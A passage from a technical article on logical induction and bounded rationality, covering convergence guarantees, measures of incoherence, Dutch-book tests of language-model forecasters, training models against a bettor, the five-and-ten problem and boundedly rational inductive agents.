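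Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that is true. The proof follows the pattern of logical induction. For each model, there are gamblers who bet against forecasts that violate it, and the forecaster chooses predictions so that the gamblers' combined bets cannot win. A gambler bets only when its earlier bets are nearly settled and its expected gain, if the model is true, is at least some fixed fraction of what it could lose. Kosoy counts the expected gain that a forecast offers such a gambler as the forecast's error, and shows that if the model is true, these errors have a finite sum over all time.

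The theorem doesn't give a figure for this sum or a date by which the errors become small. Kosoy also sets aside computing time. The result extends the method to a more realistic kind of learning but doesn't make it faster.

The weights in the proof are useful for counting mistakes, though. Kosoy gives the kth gambler a weight of 1/k² and its copy with budget b a further weight of 1/b³, and these shrink far more slowly than 2^(−k−b). With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most π⁴/36, or about $2.71, and the forecaster does not let them gain anything overall. By the same calculation as before, the 20th gambler's copy with a budget of $1 can therefore gain at most 2.71 × 400, or about $1,080, instead of $6 million. For a gambler in place 2^100, the limit is about 4 × 10^60 dollars. That is still too large to be useful in practice, but it has 61 digits, while the earlier limit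 had about 10^29 digits.

A reasoner could meet the logical induction criterion with either set of weights, but its mistakes might last vastly longer with one than with the other.

### Whether the guarantees matter in practice

One published criticism of logical induction is that its guarantees concern the limit, so little follows from them about any real reasoner. The criterion requires only that a trader's profit be finite, so a reasoner can meet it whether it corrects a fault on the second day or after a billion years. On any given day, only finitely many of the infinitely many traders have joined the firm, so knowing that the criterion holds isn't enough to tell whether the reasoner has begun to correct a particular fault.

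The critic imagines changing the algorithm so that it stops adding traders at some point far beyond our lifetimes. The changed algorithm is no longer a logical inductor, and the theorems as they stand no longer apply to it, yet every price that anyone alive will see is the same as before. The critic concludes that if those prices are any good, it must be for some reason other than the criterion.

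The criticism also includes an analogy with finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the curve's slope to improve each guess, and often gets very close in a few steps. Trying all fractions one at a time in an arbitrary order also gets as close as one likes eventually, but it's useless. A list of traders in arbitrary order resembles the second method, since the early places could all go to traders with nonsensical strategies.

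Defenders reply that much of theoretical computer science is about limits, and that logical induction was meant to show that certain goals are achievable at all. They point to neural networks, the layered networks of adjustable numbers behind most modern AI. In theory, the network that makes the fewest errors on a large enough set of examples will also do well on new ones. Finding that network is too hard in general, so engineers adjust the numbers a little at a time to reduce the errors. This works well, though nobody fully understands why. Defenders expect logical induction to have efficient analogues too, for some large and natural class of problems.

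They add that no learner can be guaranteed to succeed by a fixed date in every case. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until day one million, no learner can tell them apart on day 1,000. Ordinary Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it on the evidence, also takes longer when the true hypothesis starts with a low probability. A single trader can check a growing number of sentences for contradictions, or buy a share each day in every proven theorem it has time to list. In the second case, the limit of $6,291,456 for 20th place applies to the total underpricing of all those theorems.

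A second critic thinks the comparison with neural networks is too favourable to logical induction. Nobody has proved that training a network must be slow on the problems people care about, so a practical method was always possible. But we already know that no program can calculate how long to run logical induction before trusting a probability. Even if an algorithm needed little computation for each day, its user still wouldn't know how many days to run it.

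That is true of a rule that has to work for every sentence, but it doesn't show that a reasoner must be slow on the sentences people ask about, many of which may have short proofs or follow simple patterns. The first criticism is harder to answer. A reasoner can do terribly for any finite number of days and still meet the criterion, so the criterion guarantees nothing about a particular day. The algorithm has calculable limits, but they come from the weights and the order of the list, which the criterion doesn't specify.

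Defenders suggest putting traders with shorter programs first, because they think simple patterns are more likely to matter than complicated ones. The first critic agrees that a good order might work well, but thinks the success would then be due to the order. Neither side had proved that such a list leads to good probabilities within a reasonable time. Programs can approximate many uncomputable objects with guaranteed accuracy, which makes those objects useful in practice. A researcher who hopes to build on logical induction wrote in 2026 that logical inductors are technically computable, but that no one knew of a way to approximate them with such a guarantee.

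## Getting coherence sooner by guarding against fewer traders

The logical induction criterion covers every efficiently computable trader and infinitely many sentences, which is partly why it guarantees nothing by a fixed date. A reasoner that considers only a finite set of sentences, or guards against only a finite list of betting strategies, can have numerical guarantees.

### Measuring incoherence in a finite set of beliefs

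Suppose a reasoner gives probabilities to some sentences, and we know which combinations of true and false are possible. A bettor can buy or sell shares in any of the sentences, up to one share in total. The exploitability of the probabilities is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee within this limit. If a sentence and its negation both cost 60 cents, the bettor does best by selling half a share in each. It receives 60 cents and pays out 50, so the exploitability is 0.10.

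Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, also measured incoherence by the rate at which a bettor can make an incoherent bookmaker lose. The bets must be limited somehow, because doubling every bet doubles the profit, and they compared several limits. Suppose the reasoner makes the same 60–60 mistake about ten unrelated sentences. With one share to trade in total, the bettor still makes only 10 cents. If it could trade a whole share in every sentence, it would make 20 cents from one mistake and $2 from all ten. Exploitability as defined here therefore measures the worst fault, not how many faults there are.

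It also equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, if distance means the largest change to any one probability. For 60–60, the nearest coherent probabilities are 50–50, so each probability changes by 0.10.

To prove one direction, suppose some coherent probabilities are all within d of the reasoner's. If they were the true probabilities, the bettor would make at most d per share on average. It trades at most one share, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than an average one, so the exploitability is at most d. For the other direction, suppose the bettor can guarantee no more than d. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a single set of coherent probabilities under which every possible bet makes an average profit of at most d. Those probabilities must be within d of the reasoner's for every sentence, because otherwise the bettor could average more than d by trading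 its one share on a sentence with a larger gap.

*Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) points out that computer scientists and philosophers had worked separately on measuring inconsistency. Computer scientists measured how far one must change a set of probabilities to make it consistent, while philosophers, including Schervish and colleagues and later Julia Staffel, measured guaranteed losses. The paper shows that measures from the two fields correspond.

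A linear program can find the exploitability by maximising a quantity subject to constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the bets and the guaranteed profit. Each possible way of assigning true or false to the sentences adds a constraint that the bets must earn at least that profit. The calculation doesn't require knowing which sentences are true.

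The result depends on which combinations count as possible. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, proposed using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. A reasoner that gives each of the ten values of a distant digit of pi a probability of 1/10 has an exploitability of 0.90 if only the true value counts as possible, and 0 if all ten do.

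### What small checks miss

The linear program is fast when the list of possible combinations is short, but the list can double with each added sentence. De Bona and Finger note that checking a set of probabilities for coherence is NP-complete. A solution is quick to verify because, if 60 probabilities are coherent, some weighted mixture of at most 61 combinations produces them. The difficulty is finding those combinations, since a method that always did so in polynomial time would also give a polynomial-time method for every other problem with quickly verifiable solutions. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

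A reasoner can instead check only small groups of sentences. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers bettors who can trade in at most k sentences at once. For any fixed k, checking whether such a bettor can profit takes time polynomial in the number of sentences, if the reasoner already knows which combinations of truth values are possible within each group. For example, sixty sentences contain 34,220 groups of three, each with at most eight combinations.

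Small checks can miss a contradiction completely. Let A, B and C be three switches, each either on or off, and suppose the reasoner is certain of three sentences:

- A differs from B.
- B differs from C.
- A differs from C.

Any two of these sentences can be true together, so checking every pair reveals no problem. But a switch has only two positions, so at most two of the three sentences can be true. A bettor who sells one share in each collects $3 and pays out at most $2. That guarantees a profit of at least $1 on three shares, so the exploitability is 1/3. The nearest coherent probabilities are 2/3 for each sentence.

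Larger groups only postpone the problem. Suppose 101 switches stand in a ring and the reasoner is certain that each differs from the next. Any 100 of these beliefs can be true together, but not all 101. The bettor would have to trade in all of them to make a dollar, which is less than a cent per share. As the ring grows, contradictions of this kind become harder to find and earn less per share.

Small checks can also detect a fault but underestimate it. Suppose a reasoner gives 51% to "A and B", 50% to "A and not B", and 80% to A. The first two sentences can't both be true, but their probabilities add up to 101%, so a check of pairs finds an exploitability of 0.005. Every other pair is coherent. But A is true exactly when one of the first two sentences is, so its probability should equal their sum. The gap is 21 points, and closing it requires changing all three probabilities by 7 points,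 so the real exploitability is 0.07. De Bona and Finger used beliefs like these to prove that no measure of incoherence can change smoothly, be zero only for coherent beliefs, and be unaffected by every belief that isn't part of a minimal contradiction.

Even partial repairs improve accuracy immediately. Dragonevskiy extends an older theorem to show that if beliefs fail the checks of small groups, replacing them with the closest beliefs that pass (measured by squared differences) improves the Brier score whatever is true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. In the 60–60 case, the repair lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.52 to 0.50, whichever sentence is true.

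### Competing with a fixed list of strategies

A reasoner that has to do well only against a fixed list of strategies can have a guarantee for a fixed number of rounds. In prediction with expert advice, a forecaster sees the predictions of N strategies in each of T rounds, makes its own prediction, and then learns the outcome. Each prediction receives a loss between 0 and 1, depending on how wrong it was. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any strategy.

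A standard method starts with equal weights for all the strategies and predicts their weighted average. After each round, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−η × cost), where η is a small number that sets how quickly the forecaster adjusts. For squared error and many other costs,

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The term (ln N)/η is the price of not knowing which strategy is best, and ηT/8 is the price of reacting too strongly to single rounds. The two are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

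regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, each term is about 93, so the regret is at most about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses. A million strategies would raise the limit only to 263.

We can apply the same weights to traders. Suppose TradingFirm contains only 1,000 traders, none of which can win or lose more than 50 cents in a round, and raises the weights of those that win. MarketMaker prevents the combined trader from gaining more than a trivial amount, so no single trader can be more than about $186 ahead after 10,000 rounds. Suppose one of them is the trader from the earlier calculation, which profits when the prices of a sentence and its negation don't add up to $1, limited here to half a share in each. It gains at least 2.5 cents whenever the total is off by 5 cents or more, so the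 total can be off by that much in at most about 7,400 of the 10,000 rounds.

This guarantee is weak but improves with time. If the firm plans for a million rounds, at most about 74,000 of them, or 7.4%, can be bad. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues allowed up to 126 million bad days for a trader in 20th place.

The guarantee covers only the strategies on the list. A strategy that is not on it can win in every round, and if every strategy on it is poor, the forecaster may be poor too. The limit on each trader's winnings also grows with the square root of T, so a trader could still win an unlimited amount over endless rounds. A reasoner that meets this standard therefore need not be a logical inductor. The method also requires each bet's result before the next round. A bet against a contradiction pays the same in every possible world, so its result is known at once, but a bet on Goldbach's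 conjecture may never be settled.

### Incoherence in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give probabilities for future events. A finite Dutch book can measure how incoherent those probabilities are, even though the models were not built to meet any betting standard.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten small checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, each on two to four related questions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as exploitable as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks on questions from forecasting websites.

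Models that did better on the checks generally made more accurate forecasts, but repairing the answers did not reliably improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others. Adjusting answers for a particular check doesn't guarantee that they will pass it, either. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. Averaging each answer with the next gives about 55% for the question and 65% for its rewording, which are still 10 points apart.

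Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed exploitability for whole sets of questions instead of checking selected rules. They showed 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. The main tests covered 100 combinations of stock and date.

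In one case, the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each separate event and sells a third of a share in the combined event makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, had the lowest average exploitability, at about 0.002, which is still about 40 times what rounding could produce. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

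GPT-OSS-120B was more incoherent on questions with more logical connections, even when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions the same. Irrelevant remarks could have a larger effect. When Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent. Some raised exploitability about tenfold, including the most harmful one, which mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

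GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions at once. The relations between these events are simple, so the model could keep its answers consistent with them. In separate sessions, it had no record of its earlier answers. A logical inductor always has such a record, because its traders can compare any prices it has published.

### Training a model against a bettor

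*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using exploitability as a penalty during training, since a program can compute it from the model's answers alone. Other training may also reduce incoherence. According to Andrews, one group rewarded a model only for accurate forecasts and found that it also did better on Paleka and colleagues' checks.

Dragonevskiy tried training small models against a bettor. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its "pre-registered" criteria were dated files in the project's own records. Before training, the models were already nearly coherent on most questions within one format, but they answered the same question differently in Russian and in English. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the typical exploitability within one format was 0.0001, while the average profit between the two formats was 0.064.

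A theorem in the paper gives one possible cause. Suppose two authors disagree about a claim, and each has a different favourite style that they use 80% of the time. A model that predicts their texts perfectly gives the claim a probability of 80% in one style and 20% in the other. A bettor can sell a share in the claim for 80 cents in the first style and buy one for 20 cents in the second, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. The model is still predicting well, because style is evidence about who wrote a text. But a user's choice of language is not evidence about the claim, and more training on the same kind of text would not remove the difference.

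In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for answering factual questions correctly. The model also received a penalty equal to the most a bettor could make by betting on just two of its answers, either for a statement and its negation or for the same statement in two formats. Over four runs, typical exploitability on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on facts alone.

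Two of the four runs collapsed, with accuracy on simple chains of reasoning falling to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two ways this happens. A model can leave the bettor nothing to exploit by giving 50% to everything, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with one another but have nothing to do with the truth.

A second experiment weakened the bettor's penalty and added another for wrong probabilities on statements whose truth was known. It also kept the best version of the model from each run. Eight of ten runs then met the stability standard, and one of the other two missed it narrowly. A later test used the known-truth penalty without the bettor:

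| Training | Exploitability on negations (median) | Profit between two formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Facts and known-truth penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported |
| Facts, known-truth penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

The bettor was necessary for agreement between formats, but the known-truth penalty alone produced part of the improvement on negations. Training against two-answer bettors also made the model more coherent on some three-sentence patterns it had not trained on, such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". Dragonevskiy's theory had predicted no such improvement. With the same settings, one of four runs of the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed. Four more runs with adjusted settings did not collapse, but four runs are too few to show that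 the problem is solved.

### Coherent and overconfident

A model that assigns probability 1 to a statement and 0 to its negation is coherent, even if the statement is false. Dragonevskiy re-examined the untrained 7-billion model and found that it was close to maximally confident on most questions, including questions about invented people and objects. Its near-zero exploitability therefore came at least partly from overconfidence. The 1.5-billion model looked less coherent, but its probabilities were more moderate.

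Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found the same effect with two-step questions, such as where a film's director was born. A model should be no more confident about the whole question than about the second step when given the director's name. When asked for its confidence, a 30-billion-parameter model nearly always gave a figure close to 100%, so it seldom broke this rule. When Matta and colleagues instead asked each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence, the model broke the rule on 31% of the questions. They caution that a violation could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the spread of its answers is a poor measure of them.

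## Making decisions before beliefs are coherent

An agent has to act long before its probabilities are coherent. The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to choose a utility, a number that measures how well things turn out, and take the action that the inductor estimates has the highest expected utility. This can go wrong even when the inductor satisfies the logical induction criterion, because bets can't correct a belief about an action the agent never takes.

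### Expected values of uncertain quantities

Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that provably picks out exactly one number. They mostly use variables with values between 0 and 1. For example, one such variable is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, and another is the output of a long computation.

The usual way to find an expected value is to multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results. An incoherent reasoner can get an impossible answer this way. For example, if a variable can't exceed 1 but the reasoner hasn't yet learned that the variable has only one value, it might give 90% probability to "between 0.8 and 0.9" and also 90% to "between 0.9 and 1". Using the lower end of each range, it would calculate an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.53.

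Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the variable X exceeds each of k evenly spaced thresholds:

E(X) = (1/k) · [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k−1)/k)]

With ten thresholds, a reasoner that is sure X is 0.5 gives probability 1 to X exceeding 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and probability 0 to X exceeding the other five. E(X) is the average of these probabilities, 0.5, and such an average always lies between 0 and 1. The reasoner uses n thresholds on day n, so the estimate becomes steadily more precise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's expected values converge, and that it learns to make the expected value of a weighted sum match the weighted sum of the expected values.

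To compare actions, the agent also needs conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. Without the cap, a reasoner that hasn't learned how "and" works might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, making the conditional probability 1,200%. *Logical Inductor Lemmas* defines the expected utility of an action as the average, over all the thresholds, of the conditional probability that utility exceeds the threshold given that the agent takes the action.

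### The five-and-ten problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) applies this design to an easy decision. Every day the agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility is the number of dollars divided by 10. It takes the $5 if the inductor gives that action a higher expected utility, and otherwise takes the $10. For some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the $5, even though taking the $10 would give it more utility.

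Suppose one trader starts with most of the money, which can happen because each trader's starting share depends on its place in an arbitrary list. This trader bets that utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and about 0 if the agent takes the 10. The other traders have too little money to move these estimates much, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are void since the agent didn't take it. It can make the same bets the next day.

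Such a conditional bet consists of ordinary shares. If a share in "the agent takes the 10" costs 4 cents, and a share in "the agent takes the 10 and its utility is above 0.5" costs 1 cent, then the conditional probability of a utility above 0.5 is 25%. To bet against it, the trader sells one share in the longer sentence for 1 cent and uses the cent to buy a quarter of a share in the shorter one. If the agent took the 10, the trader would owe a dollar and collect 25 cents. If the agent takes the 5, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. A better-informed trader on the other side of the bet also breaks even, so it never gets the money it would need to correct the price.

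The agent's belief about the 10 is false, but no trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities conditional on a sentence are themselves a logical inductor for the axioms plus that sentence. This result doesn't help if the agent takes the 5 today, because "the agent takes the 10 today" then contradicts the axioms. Once the deductive process shows this, no plausible worlds remain in which a trader could profit, so the criterion allows any conditional prices.

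In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that a logical inductor would choose correctly in this case if it had to respect everything already proved, because "If the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" is easy to prove. The example stands for harder decisions, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience. Another commenter suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that the pessimistic trader would still lose nothing, because it loses its bets only if the agent actually takes the 10.

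The example is a worst case, and with a different list of traders the agent might well take the 10. Eisenstat defended using it by saying that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider a hostile trader with plenty of money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question.

### Forced exploration

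One remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Garrabrant considers a rule under which the agent takes an action whenever the inductor's probability that it will take that action falls below some small number ε. If the inductor becomes nearly sure that the agent won't take the 10, the agent takes it, and the pessimistic trader loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

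The rule applies to terrible actions too. If ε is 1 in 1,000, an agent that makes a million decisions would try each bad option about a thousand times. Exploration can also become rarer over time. *Logical Inductor Lemmas* considers an agent that explores on a shrinking share of days, approaching zero, but still tries every action infinitely often. Roughly, the share of days on which it takes actions it estimates to be clearly worse also approaches zero. This doesn't protect the agent from a fatal action, because it would still try that action eventually and a single trial would kill it.

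Garrabrant sees a larger problem, which is that an action taken as an experiment can have different results from the same action taken because it looks best. Suppose utility is

(dollars taken + 100 × the inductor's probability that the agent takes the 5) / 1000

An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets (5 + 100)/1000, or 0.105, once the inductor has learned this, while one that reliably takes the 10 gets 0.010. But by the time the agent explores, the inductor's probability for that day is already fixed, so taking the 10 always looks better by 0.005. The agent learns to take the 10 and misses the much larger reward. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind.

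*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) constructs a custom solution to another problem for logical-inductor agents and predicts that the true solution will not use exploration.

Exploration also does not help an agent that knows too much. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent sees the result of a coin toss and a powerful predictor does not. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets a large bonus to the extent that the predictor expects it to take the 5 on tails. Once the agent sees heads, it can no longer affect what it would have done on tails, so it takes the 10. On tails there is no bonus, so it takes the 10 again. It therefore gets 0.010 either way. If it took the 5 on tails and the 10 on heads, it would get 0.005 on tails and 0.110 on heads, an average of 0.0575.

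Before the toss, the agent would want to commit to taking the 5 on tails. Poker players face the same problem, since playing a weak hand in the way that is most profitable for that hand can show opponents when they have a strong one. An ordinary Bayesian agent could go back to the probabilities it started with and choose a plan for both results. Garrabrant writes that nobody knows how to do this for a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from updating a fixed set of starting probabilities.

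### Hypotheses that promise a reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) judges an agent by its choices and does not require it to have a probability for every sentence. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, which may differ between rounds, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given. The agent aims for the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

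The agent also announces an estimate of its reward in each round. A hypothesis is a program that does the same two things: it recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory judges the agent against a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. It has two requirements:

1. The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of its estimates minus its rewards must end up at or below zero, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing.
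2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward from these tests minus the total it promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Either requirement alone is easy to meet. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chooses, and it can avoid having to test any hypothesis by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can predict more. An agent that meets both must raise its estimates to what a reliable hypothesis predicts and then choose well enough to receive that much reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call such an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

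In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis is "take the 10 and expect a utility of 1". Taking the 10 gives a utility of 1 in every test, so the hypothesis's record never falls below 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is always 1. The agent is not allowed to keep overestimating its reward, so its average reward must approach 1, and only the 10 gives that much. Pessimism about the 10 cannot prevent the test, because a hypothesis can only recommend an option and promise a reward for it, and cannot bet that another option is bad.

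The promises are necessary because the hypothesis with the highest average reward is not always the best one to follow. Suppose every option is a number, and the reward for choosing it is that number. One hypothesis always picks the largest, and another often picks worse options. If the agent tests the first mainly in rounds where every number is small, the second can have the higher average. Promises correct for this because the agent judges each hypothesis against the reward it promised for that particular round.

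### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the smaller of the reward it promises and its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited total.

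Suppose the five-and-ten problem has only two hypotheses. "Take 5" promises 0.50 and starts with 0.50, and "take 10" promises 1.00 and starts with 0.25. Each receives an allowance of 0.10 per round for these few rounds.

| Round | Bid of "take 5" | Bid of "take 10" | Agent takes | Reward | Account of "take 10" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | $5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
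| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | $10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

In round 4, "take 10" pays 0.55 and receives 1.00, which leaves it with 1.10 including its allowance. From then on, it can afford to bid the full amount it promises, and it wins every round.

If the 10 had really paid nothing, "take 10" would have lost its 0.55 in round 4 and had only its new allowance of 0.10 left. If its allowance stayed the same, it would not outbid "take 5" again until round 10. As allowances shrink, the gaps between failed tests grow longer.

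This meets both requirements. A hypothesis never bids more than it has, so no account can fall below zero. The agent's total overestimation therefore can't exceed the total of all allowances, which is small compared with the number of rounds. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate saves its allowances until it can bid enough to win, so the agent tests it again and again. If the agent still rejects it infinitely often, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited total of allowances by delivering less than it promised.

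The choice of allowance affects how quickly the agent learns. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving the ith hypothesis 1/(n · i²) in round n. The figures below follow from that formula. Over the first million rounds, the allowances add up to about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.000024 per round on average. Over those rounds, a false hypothesis in first place can fail at most 28 tests against a rival that bids 0.50. But if "take 10" were in tenth place and started with nothing, it would need more than 10^21 rounds to accumulate the 0.50 it has to beat.

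An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets the conditions and would reduce this wait to about 660 rounds. The false hypothesis in first place could then fail about 4,000 tests in a million rounds instead of 28. The criterion permits either allowance, so the guarantees in the limit again don't reflect a large difference in speed.

The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis can use up to about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) steps multiplied by a factor that can grow almost as slowly as one likes. Only finitely many hypotheses have received an allowance by any round, and the agent only has to find the highest of their bids, whereas MarketMaker has to search through tables of prices.

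If a BRIA keeps facing real choices in which it estimates its reward to be below 1, it can't run within the same time limit as its hypotheses. Otherwise, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in each of those rounds, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would have to test this hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, but could never do so.

### What such an agent learns

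Suppose a fast program can identify an option in each round that guarantees at least a certain reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward will, in the long run, be at least the average of those guarantees. They interpret this as protection against schemes that extract money. If an option guaranteeing 0.5 is always available to the agent, no series of tempting offers can hold its long-run average below 0.5, though it may lose any finite amount while learning.

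They also consider a choice designed to defeat an agent that knows what it will choose. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option an agent takes, the other is better, so an agent that knew every logical fact would know it was taking the worse option. A BRIA avoids the contradiction because it doesn't need to know the value of an option it doesn't take. The second option pays 0 every time the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the 0.5 in all but a fraction of rounds that tends to zero.

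BRIAs also learn to leave the smaller prize in Newcomb's problem if leaving it reliably brings the larger one.

The result for unpredictable rewards resembles the one about distant digits of pi. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount or a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. If no program can predict these digits within the agent's time limit, the agent learns to take the digit when the known amount is below 0.5 and the known amount when it is above 0.5. More generally, if an option's rewards look random to every program with the agent's computing time, the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as that option's.

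Oesterheld and colleagues avoid judging an agent by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned. They give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent chooses the first option with probability p. That option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is always worth p/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1.00. An agent that always chooses the second has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret in this problem also minimises reward. This is a good reason not to use regret when rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's behaviour, though it doesn't count against using regret in ordinary forecasting.

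### Two learning agents in a game

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Garrabrant found that forced exploration leads a logical-inductor agent to defect even against an opponent that tries to imitate it, because the opponent can't predict the exploratory moves.

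Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can learn to cooperate. More generally, two BRIAs can get arbitrarily close to any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, which here is 0.3. Any BRIA whose hypotheses include the simplest ones gets at least this amount on average in the long run.

The proof that cooperation is possible uses a pair of agents that each estimate a payoff of 0.5 and cooperate in most rounds. Occasionally one agent tests defection, and the other defects in the same rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than 0.5 therefore gets only 0.3 in every test. Its record falls without limit, so the agents can reject it forever and keep cooperating.

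The agents in this proof coordinate their tests, so the theorem doesn't show that two agents running separate auctions would learn to cooperate. The theorem also allows a pair that defects 99% of the time, since their average payoff of 0.304 is above 0.3. The freedom that makes cooperation possible also lets an agent test a hypothesis only under unfavourable conditions.

### Better choices for fixed rewards

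A BRIA's choices become hard to improve on, in the sense that no hypothesis in the set can keep predicting more reward than the agent does and be right whenever the agent tests it. The agent has to estimate the reward only for the option it chooses, and its estimates need not be coherent probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their requirements would also make an agent's beliefs coherent. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that chooses partly at random.

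The theory covers only the reward in the current round. An option that gives no reward in this round but leads to much better options in the next looks worthless to the agent. Planning over many rounds would need a different theory, or rewards that already include the value of what comes later.

The rewards also come from outside the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, someone has already decided that $10 is worth 1 and $5 is worth 0.5, and the auction determines which choice earns more. The auction can correct false promises about rewards, but not the rewards themselves. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, its designer would have to replace these preferences with numbers before the auction could start, which would remove the cycle, because no three numbers can represent it.

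## Why correcting preferences differs from correcting beliefs

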